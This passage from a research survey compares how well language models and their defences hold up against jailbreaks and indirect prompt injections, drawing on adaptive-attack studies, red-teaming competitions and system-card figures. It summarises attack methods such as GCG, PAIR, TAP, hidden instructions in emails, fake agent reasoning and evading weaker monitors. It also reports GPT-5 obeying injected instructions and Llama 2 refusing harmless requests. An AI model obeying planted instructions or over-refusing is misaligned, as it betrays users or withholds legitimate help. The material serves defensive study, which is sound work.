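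Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if there are enough very hard requests. The share of requests whose chance of success per attempt is below some small p must be roughly proportional to p^b. With b = 0.28, the share with a chance below one in a million is only 3.6 times smaller than the share with a chance below one in 10,000.

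Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request worked on it within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no such tail of very hard requests, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

A developer who strengthens the model's defenses on the requests where attacks succeed most easily can therefore greatly reduce the average success rate on one attempt without protecting the model for long against repeated attempts. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack might eventually work on any request, but the data can't establish this, because 10,000 failures aren't enough to distinguish a request that never works from one that works once in a million attempts.

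Forecasts far beyond the tested range are also uncertain because the formula is in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success doesn't follow a clean power law. Other researchers had found that success rises faster after very many attempts, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the test sets. Once attacks begin to succeed on the hardest request in a set of 159, no harder ones remain to slow the rise in the average success rate.

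### Attacks adapted to a particular defence

An attacker who makes random changes wastes most attempts. One who knows how a defence works can do much better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed this with 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated searches not adapted to the defence.

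Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose a suitable attack for each defence from four kinds:

- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training read how the defence worked, wrote an attack, saw how well it did and tried again. It had 32 sessions of five tries for each request, and training between sessions made it a better attacker.
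- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks from a growing pool.
- The gradient attack was GCG, which they used on only one defence.
- For the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks on 11 of the defences. They reflect the best result of many attempts.

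| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
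| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent on a dummy task to expose injections | 95% |

The remaining defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether text can distract a model from repeating a secret key. The attacker got past it and made the model do a different task with more than 80% accuracy.

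Only 2% of *AgentDojo*'s fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, compared with 96% of the adapted ones. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence. When the attacker had full knowledge of it, the search found injections that took effect during the user's real task but not during the dummy task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

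Hughes and colleagues had also attacked a model with Circuit Breakers, and their random changes succeeded on 52% of requests within 10,000 attempts. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 100% of requests with far fewer tries per session. This suggests that a few well-informed attempts can achieve more than thousands of random ones, although the comparison is loose because the two studies scored answers differently and the reinforcement learning attacker could see the probability the model assigned to the harmful text.

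People, as a group, did even better. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while in every case at least one participant succeeded. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a well-resourced attacker could break each defence, but did not try to measure the resources needed. A defence that made attacks take a hundred times more resources would still have counted as broken. The researchers acknowledge that detectors remain useful against unsophisticated attackers.

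The study affects how to interpret comparisons between models of different sizes, though it doesn't make any itself. If a developer trains each new model on all the attacks published so far, a benchmark made of those attacks will show robustness improving with every release, even if a newly adapted attack works as well as ever.

### Robustness measured in computation

Attack attempts take different amounts of computation. One step of GCG tests over a hundred candidate strings on the target, while a ready-made jailbreak template takes a single query. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the attacker's effort in calculations rather than attempts. They compared three attacks, each with up to ten steps per request: GCG, a random choice from eight templates, and PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompt after seeing the target's reply.

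The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 chat models on HarmBench. The first figure in each cell is the number of calculations, in trillions per request, that the attack needed to reach a 50% success rate. The figure in brackets is the success rate after ten steps.

| Parameters | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
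| 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against GCG but does little against templates that take little computation. The success rates support this, but the calculation counts make the difference look larger than it is. Running the largest model takes about 14 times as much computation as running the smallest, which accounts for much of the twentyfold increase in the computation GCG needs. In a template attack, most of the computation goes into the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target's size.

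*Risk Under Pressure* also tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Within ten steps, templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised training, 67% after training on human preferences and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. GCG and PAIR also worked better on the two later copies than on the supervised one. The number of parameters stayed the same, so the difference came from the later training stages, which partly undid the model's earlier safety training.

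Extra safety training against attacks in ordinary language lowered PAIR's success rate on Qwen3 4B from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. In another test, GCG strings optimised on a different open model worked on 15% of requests with Qwen3 8B. Attackers can therefore avoid some of the computation needed to attack a large model, though in this test further optimisation soon stopped helping.

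All of these targets were small open models, and none of the attacks adapted to a defence.

### The capability gap

The attacker's capability could matter as much as effort. In PAIR, for example, a better attacking model should rewrite failed prompts more effectively. Panfilov and colleagues tested this with more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 22 attacking models and 29 targets. Leading commercial models of early 2025 were included only as targets.

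Safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks. The researchers therefore first retrained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, which changed their MMLU-Pro scores by at most four percentage points. Each attacker then used four methods meant to resemble what people do:

- PAIR ran five separate conversations with five rounds of rewriting in each.
- TAP also rewrote prompts, but branched into several versions at each round and kept only the best.
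- PAP tried 25 persuasion strategies without learning from the replies.
- Crescendo led up to the harmful request gradually.

The researchers tried each attack method 24 or 25 times on each of 50 HarmBench requests, and counted the method as successful on a request if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target models, they used the success rate of the best method.

An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its capability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering. This suggests that persuasion matters, though capable models tend to score well in every subject.

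More capable targets were harder to attack. The highest success rate any attacker achieved fell slowly as the target's MMLU-Pro score rose to about 62%, the best attacker's own score, and quickly above that. The decline followed part of a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve, which explained 83% of the variation between targets after the researchers excluded four early Llama models.

To predict success for a particular pair, Panfilov and colleagues converted each score s, written as a fraction, to log-odds, log(s / (1 - s)). They defined the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. If p is the attack success rate, the median line across targets was

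log(p / (1 - p)) = 1.73 × gap - 0.79

When attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and the attacker should succeed on about 31% of requests. If the target scores 80%, an attacker that scores 62% should succeed on about 9% of requests, and one that scores 90% on about 65%. A chatbot that never changes could become much less secure when someone releases a better open model.

### How far to trust the curve

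The evidence about attackers is stronger than the evidence about targets. When many attackers face the same target, its safety training stays the same, so differences in success must come from the attackers. The formula also assumes that raising the target's capability offsets an equal rise in the attacker's. The evidence for this comes from comparing different targets, and the more capable ones tend to be newer and to have had more safety training, which could produce the same curve.

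Panfilov and colleagues looked at model families separately to reduce this problem. The curve from Qwen2.5 predicted the results for commercial targets quite well, but the Llama 3 models resisted attacks better than expected from their scores, which they attribute to stronger safeguards.

The four excluded models, the three Llama 2 chat models and Llama 3 8B, are stronger evidence for the same point. They scored roughly 20% to 40%, yet they resisted attackers that scored much higher. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's training made it refuse too readily, including some harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B probably had adversarial training. Excluding these models is reasonable when describing the usual pattern, but they are among the clearest cases in which robustness followed safety training rather than capability. Later Llama models were more capable, but less robust than one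 would expect from the four early models' results.

MMLU-Pro is used as a proxy for two different skills, writing a persuasive attack and recognising one, but a multiple-choice exam measures neither directly. The scores for open and commercial models also may not be comparable, because the researchers tested the open models without step-by-step reasoning but took the commercial models' scores from outside sources. If those outside tests allowed reasoning, the measured gap is too wide.

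Attackers trained specifically for the task could be more skilled at it than their general capability would suggest. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes attackers with only 1 billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their framework might miss such a jump in attacking skill, but note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer ones. In an extreme case from Go, the program that beat KataGo loses to human amateurs, so no measure of general Go skill would have predicted its success.

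The study also left out attacks that don't resemble human persuasion, such as GCG. The random changes that Hughes and colleagues used require no understanding of the target, yet with enough attempts they succeeded on most requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study's limit of 25 attempts excludes attacks that need many more tries. Among the four human-like methods, TAP worked across wider capability gaps than the others, so a better method could move the curve again.

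### Human attackers and attackers with AI

Panfilov and colleagues used the median line to forecast how well human attackers will do against future models. They represented a human attacker by a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. The table applies their formula to targets of increasing capability and compares this human with an AI attacker that always has the same score as the target.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Human attacker, fixed at 89.8% | AI attacker that matches the target |
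|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 31% |
| 80% | 64% | 31% |
| 90% | 30% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% | 31% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 31% |

The human's success rate falls towards zero, which is the basis for the forecast that people will lose their effectiveness as attackers.

However, the human score is an assumption. Few people, if any, could score 89.8% on an exam that covers law, engineering, medicine and history. For an attacker with a more realistic score of 35% and a target that scores 85%, the formula predicts success on less than 1% of requests. Yet people without exceptional exam scores have repeatedly jailbroken leading models. Either their skill as attackers is much higher than their scores suggest, or the formula doesn't apply to people.

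The forecast also doesn't account for people learning from earlier attacks. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a person who finds a trick for one request can reuse it on others, whereas the attackers in their experiments started afresh each time. People also share successful jailbreaks online, so a model may face a whole community with years of practice.

The last rows of the table are also sensitive to small errors. The predicted success rate falls from 11% to 0.7% as the target's score rises from 95% to 99%. A few faulty exam questions could account for much of that difference in score, and a higher score may not mean that the target understands manipulation better.

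Even if the forecast is right about unaided people, it doesn't apply to people who use AI. An attacker whose model keeps up with the target has a capability gap of zero, so the formula gives no reason to expect success to decline. The same is true of developers who use capable models to find weaknesses and train against them, as OpenAI does with its browser agent. The outcome then depends on which side has the better model, how much effort each side can put in and how quickly the defender can fix what it finds, and the curve covers only the first of these factors.

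Using AI to write attacks already takes little expertise. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models a harmful goal and general instructions on persuasion, then let each one talk to each of nine target models for ten turns. Unlike Panfilov and colleagues, they did not retrain the attackers to remove refusals.

The headline success rate of 97% means that for 68 of 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm rating. The rates for individual models better show how the models differ. In the table, an attacker's rate counts requests where it succeeded against at least one target, and a target's rate counts requests where at least one attacker succeeded against it.

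| Model | Role | Requests with the highest harm rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 71% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61% |
| o4-mini | Target | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 3% |

The conversations made a large difference. When the researchers put the same requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant model gave such an answer to only about 4% of them.

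Hagendorff and colleagues describe an "alignment regression", in which models that reason better also become better at undermining the safety of others. Their experiment had no weaker or non-reasoning attackers for comparison, so it doesn't test this trend. Panfilov and colleagues provide better evidence for it. General ability also wasn't enough to make Qwen3 235B an effective attacker, because it often revealed its strategy to the target or confused their roles.

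The targets' resistance didn't consistently increase with capability either. Llama 3.1 70B resisted about as well as o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, and much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 4 Sonnet's result shows that a model can withstand attackers of its own generation, at least for ten turns, but the study doesn't show how much of this is due to its capability and how much to Anthropic's safety training. The attackers also all used the same fixed instructions, which Hagendorff and colleagues think could be improved, and none learned from one conversation to the next.

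## Public attack competitions and independent testing of deployed models

People competing for prize money learn from their failures, unlike the attacking models in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment. A public competition can have hundreds of them attack many companies' models under the same rules. This compares released models more fairly than the companies' own tests do, though it still can't separate the effects of capability from those of safety training.

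The comparison also depends on the kind of attack. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that the correlation between capability and robustness varied by kind of attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested closed commercial models for Cisco, found that the models ranked differently under single-message attacks than under attacks spread over several turns.

### The agent red-teaming competition of 2025

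*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan hosted in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break their rules, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

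In 44 scenarios, each model acted as an agent with simulated tools and a policy to follow. Participants tried to make it leak private data, adopt a forbidden goal, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. In one scenario, they tried to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. They could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in data it would read, so the competition covered both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

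More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total. Gray Swan reports that attack success rates for individual models ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% per attempt, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the most resistant. But every model eventually failed in every scenario.

Hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. The overall average in that comparison, 12.7%, is higher than the rate for any single model, so the attempts must have been counted differently, and only the gap between the two kinds of attack is informative.

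Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios when one attack was tried per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios when ten were tried. An attacker could therefore often succeed just by reusing other people's attacks.

More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable on average, but Zou and colleagues found so many exceptions that they describe the relationship as minimal. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5, which they describe as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, was not proportionally more robust. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, but longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

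These pairs show that something other than capability has a large effect on robustness. They don't rule out a modest benefit from capability, which would still leave many exceptions.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition that allowed only hidden instructions. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

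In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's reply. In one, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. Instructions hidden in a marketing email tell the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged the reply.

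The rules gave participants some advantages over real attackers, because they could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any classifiers and filters around their models. But each attack was limited to one hidden text and one turn by the agent, so participants couldn't build it up gradually.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with attacks succeeding on 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least robust, at 8.5%. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, which might raise doubts about Claude coming first, but participants saw only random names for the models, and the organisers found no clear link between the attack success rate on a model and how many people attacked it.

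Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between scenarios. The model faced about 12,000 attempts in the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, or about 324 per scenario if participants spread them evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance, at least one would succeed in about 30 of the scenarios (80%). Opus 4.5 failed in only 13. Uneven effort may explain part of this difference, but the result also fits Schaeffer and colleagues' account of repeated attacks, in which some targets are far harder than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed in every scenario they faced.

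Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the less capable Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. Given the number of attempts, the differences between these rates are too large to be chance. But if capability had no effect, three models would still fall in this order one time in six. Haiku 4.5 also ran with reasoning on while the other two had it off, so capability was not the only difference.

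There was no such order across companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA, yet attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, little more than half the rate for Gemini. Meta's SecAlign 70B was less robust than the Claude and GPT models, even though it was trained specifically to resist injections. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability.

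#### Reusing attacks on other models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks once on each model. The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones could therefore wrongly conclude that it is almost invulnerable.

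This test also included two models that had not been in the competition. The attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this difference between generations comes from the design of the test, because the collection included attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

For Kimi K2, the same bias works in the other direction, because the version with reasoning was in the competition and the version without it was not. The attacks still worked less often with reasoning (30% of the time) than without it (35%), so reasoning may protect the model more than this difference indicates. However, the two versions may also have been trained differently, as with the Kimi models that Young compared.

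The most successful of the 27 strategies the researchers identified was to plant text that imitates an agent's own reasoning, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. Most models ran without reasoning, so it is unclear from this competition whether the strategy would have worked as well on the same models with reasoning turned on.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also stresses that the models differed sharply. CAISI took part in the analysis, so this is not independent confirmation. But CAISI had earlier found in a separate evaluation that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading US models, which agrees with DeepSeek's poor result in the Arena.

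### How to read a weak correlation

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models' GPQA scores with how well they resisted attacks in the 2025 competition that Zou and colleagues describe. It gives a much-quoted R² of 0.097, which means that a straight line based on GPQA scores accounts for 9.7% of the variation in robustness between models. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Since the data come from the same competition, the report reanalyzes existing evidence.

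Dziemian and colleagues found almost the same correlation in the Arena, -0.31 between GPQA score and attack success rate, meaning that attacks succeeded slightly less often on more capable models. The p-value was 0.3, so if there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time.

*INFUSE* provides a third estimate. It tested 19 models on tasks such as debugging and deploying software, with instructions hidden in the files and outputs they read. The attacks succeeded in 19.6% of single runs on average, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9%. Across the 16 models compared, the correlation between MMLU-Pro score and attack success rate was -0.28.

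Each of these correlations is very uncertain because there are so few models. The last column of the table gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. UK AISI does not say how many models it used, so for the first row we assume it used the 19 that Zou and colleagues tested.

| Source | Models | Correlation between capability and attack success | 95% confidence interval |
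|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 19 (assumed) | -0.31 | -0.67 to +0.17 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 | -0.31 | -0.74 to +0.29 |
| *INFUSE* | 16 | -0.28 | -0.68 to +0.25 |

Each result is compatible both with no relationship and with a fairly strong one in which capable models are much more robust. A study would need about 80 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of -0.31. Young's test of ten models with an automated attack was even less able to settle the question. An R² of 0.097 is therefore not proof that capability doesn't help.

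All three estimates are negative and close to -0.3, but they are not independent, because the studies tested models from many of the same companies. If they were independent, combining them would give a correlation of about -0.30, with an interval from -0.55 to almost exactly zero, which would be modest evidence of a real relationship. Models from one company also share training methods, so a sample of 13 models may provide little more information than a sample of one model per company.

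Other features of the data could strengthen or weaken the correlation. Competitions mostly include leading models, and a narrow range of capability tends to weaken a correlation. Panfilov and colleagues tested a wider range of targets, from small open models to commercial ones, and found a much closer relationship. The GPQA scores came mostly from the research group Epoch AI, and ten of the 13 models in the Arena ran without reasoning. If Epoch tested those models with reasoning, the scores are for more capable versions than the ones people attacked.

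*INFUSE* probably overstates how much capability protects a model. Its comparison included Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose shortened runs made it look safer than it was, but left out GPT-5, a capable model against which attacks succeeded more often than average. GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as a necessary part of the job. It carried them out and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

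Even a real correlation could come from safety training rather than capability. A correlation of -0.3 also wouldn't help much in choosing a model, since it leaves about 91% of the variation unexplained.

Comparing models of different sizes within a family removes some of these problems, but the results in *INFUSE* are mixed. The larger model did better in Gemma 3 (13.8% at 27 billion parameters versus 18.7% at 12 billion) and worse in Qwen2.5 (25.7% at 32 billion versus 20.9% at 14 billion).

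Changing the prompt made a much larger difference than model size did. On a set of tasks where attacks worked especially well, explicit instructions to ignore injected commands reduced the attacks' average success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. As with most such tests, nobody then revised the attacks to get around the instructions.

Attack success also depended on the harness. When the researchers moved successful attacks to the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% still worked. Some attacks would fail on a second try even in the same harness, so this drop overstates the harness's effect, but it is another reason not to treat a success rate as a fixed property of a model.

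### How long experts need to break a system

UK AISI also measures robustness by how many working hours its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests to the same model and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The experts have found one in every system they have tested.

The time needed to jailbreak a model varies widely. UK AISI compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

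UK AISI attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for known weaknesses. These tests cover the whole system, so the longer time doesn't show that the underlying model became more robust. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, and UK AISI found that basic jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems.

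A better way to separate investment from capability is to compare different requests to the same model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that experts needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model is equally capable in both cases, so capability can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Companies have put the most work into preventing biological misuse, which may also be easier to prevent because developers can block requests more freely in areas with few legitimate uses.

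UK AISI expected more capable systems to resist attacks better even without additional safeguards, but has not seen strong evidence of this. It adds that capability could make things worse when a weaker model monitors a stronger one, because an attacker can write to the stronger model in a language or code that the monitor doesn't understand. Wei and colleagues made the same argument about simple filters in 2023.

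Later tests suggest that a few hours of expert work can still be enough to jailbreak a model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking requests. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for the newer GPT-5.6 describes universal jailbreaks of this kind in every round of UK AISI's pre-release testing, some developed within hours. These times can't be added to the earlier comparison because they concern hacking rather than biology.

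The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak may also become a less useful measure of robustness. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For automated attacks, the cost of running the program matters more than the expert's time.

### Independent tests of models from 2026

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. All four were leading models in mid-2026, so such a large gap is hard to explain by capability alone. FAR.AI also says that one or more developers already use the defences it recommends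 as a minimum, which suggests that the weaker systems could have been better protected.

GPT-5.6 Sol did well in that test but much worse than Claude Opus 5 in another. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5.

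Robustness can also fall from one model to its successor. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests and added Fable 5.1 in a later round. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful.

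The table covers the two kinds of attack used on all three models. TAP is the branching search that Panfilov and colleagues also used, and the table reports its best result from several attempts at each request. In these tests, PAP makes a single attempt with a persuasive message.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP success, all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP success, all requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
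| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP success, where the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP success, where the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

TAP and PAP combined succeeded in 5.8% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Fable 5 resisted TAP better than Opus 4.8 did mostly because it returned an empty reply to many requests. Its advantage against PAP was much larger and remained when Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply.

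The decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Franco used a newer attacking model in the later round. He argues that a better attacker should have raised success rates about equally for both attacks, whereas PAP's rate rose far more than TAP's. But a better attacker might help PAP more, because PAP relies on a single message, while TAP can recover from a poor start. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter, but he has not done so.

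Each model also had its own weak points. Attacks meant to get help exploiting software flaws succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against the other two. Attacks meant to get help with psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. But on requests that endangered children, Fable 5.1 resisted TAP better than Fable 5 did, despite facing the newer attacker. Differences in safety training could explain these changes in opposite directions, but a general rise or fall in robustness can't.

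Disguises that don't adapt to the model, such as Base64, ciphers, split-up text and fixed role-plays, rarely worked. Franco made about 47,000 attempts with them on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and they succeeded 0.17% and 0.04% of the time, respectively. In 2023, Base64 alone worked on 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4. The requests and judges differ, but the drop is large enough to suggest that developers can close a well-known gap between what a model understands and what its safety training covers. Franco's adaptive attacks still succeeded, usually within one or two rounds of rewriting.

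## Developers' measurements across successive models

An outside tester such as Franco can only guess why one release did worse than the previous one. Developers are better placed to explain such changes, and they publish many of their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In Anthropic's tests, successful prompt injections became much rarer during 2026. OpenAI's models improved greatly on OpenAI's own tests but hardly at all on one that Anthropic ran. These improvements don't show that greater capability made the models more robust, because the less capable models of a generation sometimes resisted injections best.

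### Repeated attempts against Opus 4.5

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong injection attacks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. Attacks succeeded more often against rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, with rates as high as 92%.

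If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a 4.7% chance of success per attempt would give about a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rate was close to 38% for ten attempts, but less than two-thirds for a hundred.

The most likely reason is that some cases are much harder than others, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for repeated jailbreaks. If the attacks never work in 37% of cases and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the rest, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as measured. Similar attacks may also tend to fail together, which would have much the same effect.

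Opus 4.5 may still have been vulnerable in those 37% of cases, since a hundred attempts would rarely reveal a very small chance of success. The average also understates the risk to someone whose agent does one of the vulnerable tasks. In this example, at least one of a hundred attempts on such a task would succeed more than 99% of the time.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

The success of prompt injections against Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, depended heavily on what the agent was doing. VentureBeat reports from the model's system card that injections in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with reasoning on, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them.

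Those last two percentages correspond exactly to 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic later used 14 scenarios in its computer-use test of Opus 5. If the earlier test was the same size, the safeguards changed the outcome in only three scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, compares four of the company's models on four tests. The figures below are for models with reasoning on and no system-level safeguards. The first column gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, and the others give the share of single attempts that succeeded.

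| Model | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

This newer Gray Swan benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and comes from a follow-up to the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Anthropic stopped using the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The 63% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 can't go on one trend line because they come from different tests and are based on different numbers of attempts.

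Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 is more reliable, and Opus 5 is much more robust on every test. The attack success rate fell by a factor of about 13 in coding and computer use and by a factor of more than 8 in the browser. Opus 5 is also more capable than Opus 4.8 in all areas, so this pair alone would suggest that robustness and capability rise together.

Attack success rates sometimes rose, though. VentureBeat reports browser results from the Opus 4.8 card, published in May, in which attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% on Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's most capable class of model. In a July card, the rate for its successor, Mythos 5, was 29.7%, five times as high. The test had probably not changed, because both cards give 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

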